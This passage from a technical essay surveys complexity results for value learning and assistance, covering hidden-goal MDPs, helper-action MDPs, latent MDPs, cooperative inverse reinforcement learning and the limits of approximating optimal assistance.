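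The results for finite horizons assume that P ≠ PSPACE. If P = PSPACE, exact planning takes polynomial time and neither theorem shows that it is intractable. Nobody has proved that the two classes are equal, since that would also prove P = NP, which Quanta Magazine described as an open question in December 2026. A proof that P ≠ PSPACE would make the results unconditional. It could come before P versus NP is settled, since P and PSPACE could differ even if P = NP.

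One of the hardness results that Lusena and colleagues proved does not depend on an unproven conjecture. It concerns MDPs whose states are combinations of features, described by short rules for how each feature changes. Even though the agent observes the full state, finding a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Since P ≠ EXP is proven, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this.

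The proof uses unrealistically large rewards, so it is weak evidence about real tasks. But it shows that planning can be intractable even for an assistant that knows θ exactly. If planning in the Minecraft game is slow, that may be partly because the world is large, and not only because the assistant is uncertain about what the person wants. Giving the assistant a fixed objective would not remove the delay caused by the size of the world.

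### Planning without a deadline

When the horizon is infinite, the exact problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for the question of whether a policy with a high enough value exists. The result covers average reward and total reward, with or without discounting, and does not depend on any conjecture.

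Approximation is different, and the literature is inconsistent about it. In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) wrongly stated that even finding a near-optimal solution is undecidable in the discounted case. Madani and colleagues limit their approximation results to undiscounted objectives. Lusena and colleagues list infinite-horizon approximation as uncomputable in their overview table, but the theorem behind that entry covers only average reward.

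With discounting, the planner can simply ignore the distant future. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, stopping after N steps changes the value by at most

γ^N × R_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, a horizon of 66 steps is enough to compute the value to within 0.01. An algorithm can therefore compute the value to any desired precision, though not necessarily quickly. With two actions and two observations, a forward search over 66 steps covers about 5 × 10^39 sequences.

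Being able to approximate a value to any precision doesn't guarantee that we can decide whether it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and the true value is 5.001, a precise enough estimate will show that the value is above 5. But if the true value is exactly 5, no estimate can rule out a slightly larger value, so the algorithm never stops. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses the same argument for models whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. This limit hardly matters for an assistant, because a plan within 0.01 of the optimum is good enough.

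Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. For example, no algorithm can reliably tell whether the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

A fixed θ avoids this problem. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Value learning with a finite list of candidates for θ belongs to this class, because θ stays the same and the assistant sees the rest of the state. For this class, the paper gives an algorithm that approximates the probability of reaching the goal to any precision. This is possible because the planner never loses information about the hidden part of the state. Once it has ruled out a candidate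 for θ, that candidate stays ruled out, whereas in a general POMDP the state can change and make the planner uncertain again. The algorithm always finishes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does so quickly.

### When observations are informative

The hardness proofs work by keeping the planner in the dark. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, observability, compares any two beliefs b and b′ over the hidden state. Let Ob be the distribution of the next observation under belief b. Then, for some constant κ > 0,

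‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ κ × ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. In other words, beliefs that differ a lot must predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2.

Under this condition, they found an algorithm whose policy comes within ε of the optimum in time

H × (|A| × |Z|)^(C × log(|S|H/ε) / κ⁴)

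for some constant C. If κ is fixed, this is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n³ is 10^9, a typical quasipolynomial such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, and 2ⁿ is about 10^301.

The algorithm works because informative observations make old evidence redundant. Golowich and colleagues proved that if two planners start with different beliefs and see the same observations, the expected gap between their beliefs after t steps is at most |S| × (1 − κ⁴)^t. A planner can therefore discard everything except the last few steps, start from a uniform belief, and still end up with nearly the right belief.

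The guarantee is still far from practical. For the half-reliable sensor with 100 states, the planner must remember 143 steps for the bound to guarantee an expected gap below 0.01. With two actions and 100 observations, there are about 10^329 possible records of that length. Real problems may need much less memory than this, but Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for observable POMDPs in general. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which states that checking whether a logical formula can be made true takes exponential time.

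### When the hidden part is what someone wants

In value learning, the assistant already sees the situation, so its observations only have to distinguish between beliefs about θ, and only the human's behaviour carries information about θ. Observability therefore requires that, in every situation, any two different beliefs about θ give different probabilities for the human's next action.

The commuter example passes this test with two goals and two roads, because the goals give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 for taking the scenic road, so κ = 0.46. It fails if we add a third possibility, that the commuter doesn't care and picks a road at random. An assistant that is certain the commuter doesn't care expects the scenic road with probability 0.5, and so does an assistant that assigns equal probability to scenery and speed. The two assistants have completely different beliefs but make the same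 prediction, so κ = 0 and the theorem no longer applies.

This happens whenever there are more values of θ than human actions. Beliefs over |Θ| candidates have |Θ| − 1 degrees of freedom, while a distribution over |A_H| human actions has only |A_H| − 1, so if |Θ| is larger, some different beliefs must lead to identical predictions. More generally, Golowich and colleagues state that observability needs at least as many observations as states. A Minecraft player has far fewer than 10^400 actions, so the house-building game does not meet this condition.

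Having enough actions is not sufficient either. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, the first block gives no information about which of the two shapes the person wants, so κ = 0 in that situation.

Letting the human write messages provides enough possible observations to tell the possible houses apart, but planning still takes too much computation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible 100-word messages, which is about the number of possible houses. The number of possible observations is part of the base of the exponential in the running time, so a number this large makes the guarantee useless.

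θ may still be learnable when the test fails. Over two mornings, the assistant that is unsure whether the commuter prefers scenery or speed expects the commuter to take the same road twice with probability 0.61, while the one that expects random choices assigns this a probability of 0.5. A record of several mornings can therefore distinguish beliefs that give the same predictions for a single morning. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a condition based on several steps would also make planning easier.

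*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) offers a weaker condition. A decoder that guesses the hidden state from a single observation must be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For any fixed ρ, the paper's algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, with an exponent proportional to 1/ρ. Over a long enough stretch, the decoder is almost certainly right at least once, and the algorithm tracks when that probably happened instead of relying on forgetting.

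The commuter with three possible goals meets this condition with ρ = 0.42. Every finite list of goals meets it to some degree, because guessing θ at random is right with probability 1/|Θ|. But planning with a long list still takes a lot of computation. For each human action, the probabilities of the decoder's guesses sum to 1, so its success rates across all values of θ sum to at most |A_H|, and ρ is at most |A_H|/|Θ|. With 625 candidates and five human actions, ρ is at most 0.008, which multiplies the exponent by at least 125. The theorem would also need to be extended to cover value learning, because Dobson and colleagues assume that rewards depend on the observation rather than on something hidden.

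For short lists there is a simpler method. Golowich and colleagues note that planning is straightforward when the only hidden fact is which of two reward functions applies, because the belief is then a single number between 0 and 1. The planner can round that number to a grid and solve the problem as an ordinary MDP. Rounding does limited damage: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a small change in the belief changes the value by at most H times as much. The same method works for any fixed number of candidates, but the grid grows quickly. If the planner rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.01, the number of beliefs it must consider in each visible situation is:

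| Candidates for θ | Beliefs on the grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 5,151 |
| 5 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion |

So premise 3 is false when the assistant only has to choose among a handful of possible goals in a world small enough to list. Updating beliefs over 625 candidates was easy, but planning on a grid over them is infeasible.

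## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

The 1987 theorem does not settle premise 4, because its proof uses a problem in which more than a fixed goal is hidden from the planner. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) examines the case where only the goal is hidden and the person follows a fixed policy.

### The hidden-goal MDP

Their model, the hidden-goal MDP, consists of:

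- a set of states S, which both the human and the assistant can see
- a finite set of goals G, one of which the human keeps for the whole episode
- one set of actions for the human and another for the assistant
- T(s, g, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from s to s′ when the goal is g
- R(s, g, a), the reward for action a in state s when the goal is g
- π(s, g), the human's policy, which gives the probability of each human action
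- a distribution over starting states and a prior over goals

The human and the assistant take turns for a fixed number of steps. The assistant knows everything on the list except the human's goal. The policy π is the human model, with g in place of θ. It can describe any behaviour, however foolish, as long as the human does not adapt to the assistant.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of a doorman. A person walks through a grid of rooms to fetch something and must open a door before each move. The assistant can open doors in advance, which saves the person effort if they wanted to go that way. If the assistant knew the destination, it could treat the person's moves as part of how the world behaves and solve an ordinary MDP. With 20 possible destinations, the assistant is in one of 20 MDPs and does not know which.

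### Why optimal help is hard

Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if the world is deterministic. They note that for POMDPs in general, the problem is only NP-complete when the dynamics are deterministic. Deterministic world dynamics do not make the hidden-goal problem easier in this way because the human can still act at random.

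The proof reuses the game in which a planner and a coin take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. The human's goal is one of the clauses. The assistant sets some variables, the human sets the rest by tossing a coin, and the reward is 1 if the goal clause is true at the end. The visible state shows which variable comes next and whether the goal clause is true yet.

The light gives the assistant no useful information. While it is off, the goal must be one of the clauses that are not yet true, and those are the only clauses the assistant still needs to make true. Once the light is on, the assistant has nothing left to do. The assistant can therefore guarantee the reward only by making every clause true however the coin lands, which is possible exactly when the formula is true.

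So premise 4 is correct about exact solutions in the worst case. But the human in these instances tosses a coin even when one of their own variables would make their clause true, which is Boltzmann-rational behaviour with β = 0. Their actions therefore give no information about the goal, and the light comes on too late to matter. Fern and Tadepalli call the instances "quite pathological" compared with those likely to arise in practice.

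The world also behaves differently for each goal, since the same setting turns on the light for one clause but not for another. In most value learning, θ affects only the rewards and the human's behaviour. The problem is still hard without this difference. If the human switches on the light by hand when their clause comes true, the world follows the same rules for every goal and the proof still works.

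Like the 1987 proof, this one does not show that near-optimal help is hard, because a false formula may lower the best expected reward only very slightly.

### Suggestions that cost nothing

Fern and Tadepalli then defined a narrower class, the helper-action MDP, in which the human is competent, accepts useful help and loses nothing from useless help. Each human action has a matching helper action, such as opening the door that the human would walk through. For each state and goal, the human finds a certain set of actions acceptable. If the assistant's helper action matches one of these, the human takes the matching action and the assistant scores 1. Otherwise the human chooses an acceptable action and the assistant scores 0. The helper action has no other effect on the world. Autocomplete is roughly like this, because a typist can ignore a wrong suggestion.

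Optimal play is still PSPACE-complete, although the proof now needs a world with random events, which set the coin-toss variables. The human accepts every suggestion before the last one, which they accept only if their clause is true. Finding the best plan is intractable, but in these instances it would gain the assistant almost nothing, because even the worst plan loses at most one point.

A simple rule does well on every helper-action MDP. At each step, the assistant:

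1. crosses off every goal that is inconsistent with what the human has done
2. adds up, for each action, the prior probabilities of the remaining goals that make it acceptable
3. suggests the action with the highest total

The rule looks only one step ahead. Goals that have not been ruled out keep their prior weights, so the rule does not compute the full posterior.

The assistant's regret is the reward it loses by not knowing the goal. An assistant that knew the goal would never have a suggestion rejected, so the regret equals the number of rejections. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the rule's expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior over goals. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for N equally likely goals it is log₂ N.

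Their proof shows that every rejection at least halves the weight of the remaining goals. Suppose this weight is W, the assistant suggests action a, and the human rejects it and does b instead.

- If the goals that accept a weigh at least W/2, the rejection eliminates all of them, leaving at most W/2.
- If they weigh less than W/2, the goals that accept b also weigh less than W/2, because the rule would otherwise have suggested b. Only goals that accept b survive.

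After n rejections, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is always among the survivors, so its prior probability P(g) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore n ≤ log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging this limit over all goals gives the entropy:

expected rejections ≤ Σ_g P(g) × log₂(1/P(g))

With 1,024 equally likely goals, the limit is 10. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the limit falls to about 1.5.

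No assistant can do much better in general, however much computation it uses. Suppose a person walks through ten forks, each leading left or right, to reach one of 1,024 equally likely destinations. At each fork, both directions are equally likely given what the assistant has seen, so any assistant makes 5 wrong guesses on average. Fern and Tadepalli leave open whether the true worst case is nearer 5 or 10.

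### Which assumptions the guarantee needs

The prior can be wrong. If the assistant uses P′ when the true distribution of goals is P, the limit becomes

entropy of P + Σ_g P(g) × log₂(P(g)/P′(g))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly P′ fits P. In the example with one very common goal, an assistant that assumed all 1,024 goals were equally likely would have a limit of 10 instead of 1.5. This limit holds in every episode and for any true distribution, so the assistant does not need to know how common each goal is. Even if it gives the true goal a probability of only one in a million, it makes at most 19 mistakes. But if it gives the true goal a probability of zero, it has no guarantee.

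Human errors are more serious because the rule eliminates goals permanently, so a single mistake can eliminate the true one. If the rule treated only the scenic road as acceptable to someone who loves scenery, one morning on the fast road would permanently rule out scenery as their goal. The halving argument therefore does not cover the Boltzmann-rational human that most of this literature assumes, or a human who sometimes rejects suggestions they would find acceptable.

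The guarantee limits the number of mistakes, which is reassuring only if each mistake does little harm. Ten mistakes are a nuisance when the assistant is suggesting autocompletions but could be a disaster when it is deleting folders. Fern and Tadepalli had no comparable result for hidden-goal MDPs in general, where the assistant's actions can do harm.

The rule also has to add up the weights of all remaining goals. This is quick for 1,024 goals but impossible for the 10^400 goals in the Minecraft game, unless the prior has structure that simplifies the sum. If 10^400 houses were equally likely, the limit would be 1,328 mistakes, which is more than the 1,100 cells in the grid.

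How hard it is to play optimally depends on how much choice the human has:

| Acceptable actions for each state and goal | World | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Random | Best expected score | PSPACE-complete |
| At most k, for a fixed k ≥ 2 | Deterministic | Fewest mistakes in the worst case | NP-complete |
| One | Random | Best expected score | The one-step rule is optimal |
| One | Deterministic | Fewest mistakes in the worst case | Polynomial time |

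If only one action is acceptable, the person takes it whatever the assistant suggests. The suggestion cannot affect what happens next or what the assistant learns, so the assistant gains nothing by planning ahead. If two routes are acceptable, a suggestion can steer the person onto the one where their later moves will reveal more about their destination.

Fern and colleagues tested assistants with people playing in two game-like environments and navigating folders on a computer. The assistants substantially reduced the users' effort with only modest computation. Fern and Tadepalli think their entropy bound explains part of this success. This is plausible because the doorman and folder tasks both roughly fit the helper-action model.

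### The goal as part of an unknown world

Hidden-goal MDPs are closely related to the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a standard model in Bayesian reinforcement learning. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent does not know how its actions change the world, what the rewards are, or both, and it includes its belief about these unknowns in the state. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, write each combined state as a pair (s, p), where s is the visible state and p is the belief. After an action, the agent averages over p to get the probability of each next state s′, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the next belief. An optimal policy for this larger MDP is Bayes-optimal for the original problem.

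A hidden-goal MDP takes this form if we count the person's responses as part of the world. Each goal then corresponds to one possible world, and the assistant learns which world it is in by watching the person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) uses a related model in which both the person's reward and their biases are unknown. With 50 possible rewards and 20 possible biases, the assistant would have to consider 1,000 worlds.

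Planning becomes easier if the uncertainty soon disappears. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know which world it is in, whatever policy it follows. From then on, it can use the ordinary solution for that world. Suppose there are three candidate worlds, 100 visible states, five actions and a grid of 5,151 beliefs. Planning 1,000 steps ahead takes about 770 billion operations with their basic algorithm, but about 8 billion if the information horizon is 10.

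In value learning, this horizon is usually infinite. A Boltzmann-rational human could take any action under any goal, so the assistant never becomes completely certain of the goal. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) instead allows a small chance of error. A latent MDP is a set of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the agent isn't told which. Chen and colleagues assume that, for every state and action, the next-state probabilities of any two MDPs in the set differ by at least δ in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The agent can then identify the right MDP among L candidates after roughly log(L/ε)/δ² steps, with an error probability of at most ε.

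The commuter example meets this condition, although it failed the observability test. The commuter takes the scenic road with probability 0.73 if they love scenery, 0.27 if they need speed and 0.5 if they don't care, so δ = 0.23. Identifying the goal with a 1% chance of error would take on the order of 100 mornings. The condition is easier to meet than observability because it compares only individual goals, while observability also compares mixtures of them. It still fails if any situation gives no information about the goal, as when the person building with blocks places the first block.

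For separated candidates, Chen and colleagues give a quasipolynomial-time planning algorithm and show that no algorithm can be much faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Latent MDPs are a special case of hidden-goal MDPs, since T may depend on the goal. So, under that hypothesis, near-optimal planning can take more than polynomial time even if every step gives evidence about the goal. This result supports premise 4 better than Fern and Tadepalli's coin-tossing human does, although quasipolynomial time is far less than the exponential time forward search needs.

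In another case, planning is easy because the assistant learns nothing until it learns everything. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that gets no evidence about the reward until the human reveals it completely. They announce results on the hardness of this problem but prove no hardness theorem. What they do prove is that if the human has a fixed probability p of revealing the reward at each step, the assistant can plan its behaviour before that point by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

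(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average value of s once the reward is known

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The belief stays the same until the reveal, so the assistant does not have to plan over beliefs. With 625 candidate rewards, it solves 625 MDPs to calculate the second average and then one more to find its policy. The policy balances immediate reward against keeping options open. Turner and colleagues compare it to a driver without a customer who waits where many possible customers would be easy to reach.

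### When the assistant must learn the possible goals

So far the assistant has started with a list of goals and a correct model of how people pursue each one. If it has to learn these from repeated episodes, it may also need an enormous amount of experience. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, proved that for some latent MDPs with M candidates, S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the optimum takes at least on the order of

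(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. With 20 states, five actions and five candidates, the numerator is 3.2 million, and with ten candidates it is 10 billion. The hard case works like a password. One sequence of M actions earns a reward under one of the candidates, and every wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no clue to the right one.

This bound is on the number of episodes, not the amount of computation. A learner with unlimited computing power would need just as many, whereas an assistant that already knows the candidates needs none, though it still has to plan. The result therefore shows that building the prior and the human model can be a separate obstacle, one of sample complexity, but it is not evidence for premise 3 or premise 4. Kwon and colleagues also show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough if the learner finds out after each one which candidate it was facing. An assistant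 might learn this by asking people afterwards what they had wanted.

Value learning is closer to a reward-mixing MDP, in which the candidates differ only in their rewards. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) proved that the number of episodes needed must still grow faster than any polynomial in M. For small enough ε, some cases need at least (SA)^(c√M)/ε² episodes, where c is a constant. In these cases, each step has one correct action, and the rewards look like independent fair coin tosses unless the learner takes the correct action at every step.

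For a small, fixed number of candidates, the same paper gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes. The main factor is SA raised to the power 2M − 1, or to the number of steps in an episode if that is smaller. With 100 state-action pairs and long episodes, this factor is a million for two candidates and 10^18 for five. The algorithm must then find a model that matches the correlations between rewards in its data. Brute-force search can take exponential time, and Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists. Their learner also sees its rewards, while an assistant usually has to infer them from the person's behavior, so neither the bound nor the algorithm carries over directly.

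These planning results assume that the human's policy is fixed, which Fern and Tadepalli admit may be unrealistic. People who know an assistant is watching can act in ways that make their goals obvious, but this does not remove every computational limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the human and assistant both learn over repeated rounds, guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable joint reward is intractable.

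## When the person also plans around the assistant

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot poorly, because the robot never learns where the spare supplies are. Their assistance game, introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), allows for teaching by making the human a second player.

### The assistance game

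The game consists of:

- a set of states S, which both players see
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the assistant, A_R
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

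At the start, only the human learns θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. The shared reward makes teaching and learning worthwhile, even though the definition doesn't reward either directly.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A person who ignores the assistant makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. If every θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the assistant then estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. When θ is really 0.52, the total reward is 92 × 0.52 = 47.8.

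The person could instead make one of each to show that they have little preference. This lowers the value of their own two items by 0.04, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, and the total value rises to 51. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

### From two planners to one

Because the players have different information, an assistance game is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several decision-makers share a reward but each acts on its own observations. Each therefore has to allow for everything the others might have seen. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in exponential time. Because NEXP includes all of EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, and this does not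 depend on any conjecture.

Assistance games are easier because the players share all information except θ, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into an ordinary POMDP with a single planner, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for their own θ, and the coordinator observes it and updates its belief about θ.

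This POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| states, and every pair of policies in the original game has a counterpart with the same expected reward. The visible state and the belief about θ are therefore enough for optimal play.

The coordinator has to choose a rule that covers every θ, because what an action shows about the human's θ depends on what the human would have done with a different one. A trip on the scenic road identifies a scenery-lover if only scenery-lovers take that road, but it gives no information if everyone does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence on the entire human policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

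It is also what makes the reduction expensive. There are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules, so the coordinator chooses among

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

actions at every step. If each player has three actions, that is 27 when θ has two possible values and 2,187 when it has six. The finite-horizon problem is still in PSPACE, because a forward search can try the rules one at a time, but the running time can be enormous even for a short list of goals.

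### Removing the exponential factor

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. Their method works backwards from the last step and builds up a list of plans for the assistant. A plan σ consists of a first action a_R and, for each action a_H that the human might take, a follow-up plan σ[a_H]. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected reward from following σ in state s when the human's parameter is θ. For a human with a known policy, this would be

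α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × Σ P(a_H | s, θ) × Q(a_H)

where the sum runs over the human's actions and

Q(a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × α_σ[a_H](s′, θ)

is the expected value of what follows a_H, summed over the next states s′.

In an assistance game, the probabilities P(a_H | s, θ) are not given in advance. The coordinator's rule determines them, which is why the standard method has to try every rule. Malik and colleagues observe that the planner already has what it needs to work out the human's choice. It has computed the follow-up plans, and the human knows θ, so a rational human will simply take the action with the highest Q:

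α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max Q(a_H)

Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the reward that a person gets with one θ does not depend on what they would have done with another. The planner can therefore find the best rule one θ at a time. If δ is a rule, b(θ) is the belief and Q_θ is the function above for a particular θ, then

max over δ of Σ b(θ) × Q_θ(δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) × max over a_H of Q_θ(a_H)

With six possible values of θ and three human actions, computing the left side means comparing 729 rules, while computing the right side means checking 18 numbers. The planner uses the belief only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest average value over all θ. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still an optimal pair of policies, and that the time and memory needed for each step fall by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

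They tested the update on a cooking game in which θ is the recipe the human wants. On each turn, both players add one ingredient or do nothing, and they receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, and the times to find an optimal policy were:

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
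| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | failed | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | failed | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | failed | 0.31 s |

The standard method ran out of memory on a 16 GB computer when the problem had four recipes. When Malik and colleagues added a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified version took five seconds.

### Teaching by doing nothing

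Solving larger games also showed what optimal cooperation looks like. In one game, a sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and tomato soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The assistant starts by preparing meat. A person who cooks as if alone might start with any of the three ingredients if they want soup, and with meat or bread if they want a sandwich. If they pick at random among these and the assistant sees them start with bread, the probability it assigns to their wanting a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

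In the optimal solution, the person adds a tomato if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the assistant infer which dish to make. The pair loses no time, because two players can add four ingredients in two turns and a sandwich needs only three. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while a pair in which the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time.

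This works only if both players use the same code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, and that a game can have several optimal pairs. A person who follows one pair may confuse an assistant that expects another.

Malik and colleagues measured the effect of a related mismatch in a game with four recipes. The human and assistant made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human also made Boltzmann-style mistakes. They succeeded about 70% of the time when the human did not teach, and about 40% when the human neither taught nor acted rationally. It is uncertain whether real people teach this way, but Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a pilot study they describe as very preliminary.

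Their update can also plan for a human who makes mistakes. It replaces the maximum over the human's actions with an average, weighted by probabilities that depend on Q. But the proof of optimality relies on the maximum, and the result can fail without it. Suppose the right action leads to a reward of 10, and after a wrong one the assistant can either rescue the situation, for a reward of 8, or do nothing, for a reward of 0. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who expects to be rescued makes the mistake 12% of the time, and the average reward is 9.76. If they expect no rescue, they almost never make the mistake, and the average is almost 10. The best plan may therefore include a deliberately unhelpful response. The algorithm can miss this response because it discards plans that do worse than others at every belief.

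### What stays hard

The modified update reduces the number of actions to consider, but the number of plans still grows as it does in any POMDP. If the person and the assistant each have three actions, there are about 10^19 four-step plans before the algorithm discards the useless ones. The number of human actions sets the exponent in this growth, which is consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding that extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. The update also still goes through every value of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier work on assistance games used around ten or fewer values.

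Exact planning is still hard in the worst case when the human is rational, as a variation on Fern and Tadepalli's game with a logical formula shows. The assistant and a coin take turns setting the variables, θ is one of the clauses, and the human has a single button that ends the game. Pressing it earns 1 if the latest variable makes θ true, and 0 otherwise. The human cannot give a hint without ending the game, so the pair can be sure of the reward only if the assistant can make every clause true however the coin lands. Deciding whether the assistant can do this is PSPACE-complete.

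So premise 4 holds for exact solutions even when the human is perfectly rational and wants to be understood. However, the human in this example has almost no way to communicate. If they could name their clause at the start, the assistant would only have to satisfy that one. As with the hidden-goal MDP, the proof does not show that near-optimal play is hard.

### Guaranteeing 63% of the best reward

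Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi settle the question of approximation for a simpler game, in which the players repeat one short exchange many times. In each round, the human sees the current θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. θ can change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the players do.

A human policy assigns an action to each θ, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each human action. With 20 values of θ, five human actions and ten responses, there are about 10^19 pairs of policies. As in the modified Bellman update, the search can ignore the human's policy, because the human's best reply to any assistant policy is easy to find. That leaves 10^5 assistant policies, but this number grows exponentially with the number of human actions. With 50 human actions, there would be 10^50.

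Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi treat an assistant policy as a set of pairs, each made up of a human action and the assistant's response. The human always uses the pair that is best for their θ. Adding a pair never hurts, but it helps less when the set is already large, since the human is more likely to have something as good. Functions with these diminishing returns are called submodular, and good approximation algorithms for them already exist.

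The algorithm first allows the assistant to mix several responses to the same human action, which turns the search into a smooth problem that standard online learning methods can handle. It then rounds each mixture to a single response. To see how rounding can lose reward, suppose there are k human actions and each mixture gives a weight of 1/k to a response that suits a particular θ. The weights add up to 1, so the smooth version counts this θ as fully satisfied. But if we draw one response at random from each mixture, the chance that none of them suits θ is

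(1 − 1/k)^k

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The remaining 63% is the share that the algorithm guarantees.

Over T rounds, the human and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a change of policy, the shortfall grows only as about √T. The computation time is polynomial in T and in the numbers of preferences, human actions and responses.

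The guarantee requires the human to run the optimisation algorithm and follow its output, which is a strong assumption. Like the learner in a reward-mixing MDP, the assistant also sees its reward after every round, which is unusual in value learning.

### Why no efficient algorithm does better

Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm never answers yes wrongly and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it with at least a fixed probability. Most researchers expect RP and NP to differ.

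The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to find the k sets in a given collection that together cover the most elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover much more than 63% of the elements. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a possible θ, each set is a response, and the human has k signals that don't affect the reward. A response earns 1 if its set contains θ. The assistant can attach only one response to each signal, so choosing the best policy means choosing the best k sets.

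Suppose a café machine can make 200 different drinks, each acceptable to some of its 1,000 customers, but has only ten buttons. Deciding which drinks to assign to the buttons is a coverage problem. With 1,000 buttons, every customer could have their own, and the problem would disappear. The problem is hard because there are fewer signals than preferences, so it matters less when people can explain what they want in words. But a vocabulary large enough to name every preference can be too large to search, as with the 10^400 Minecraft houses.

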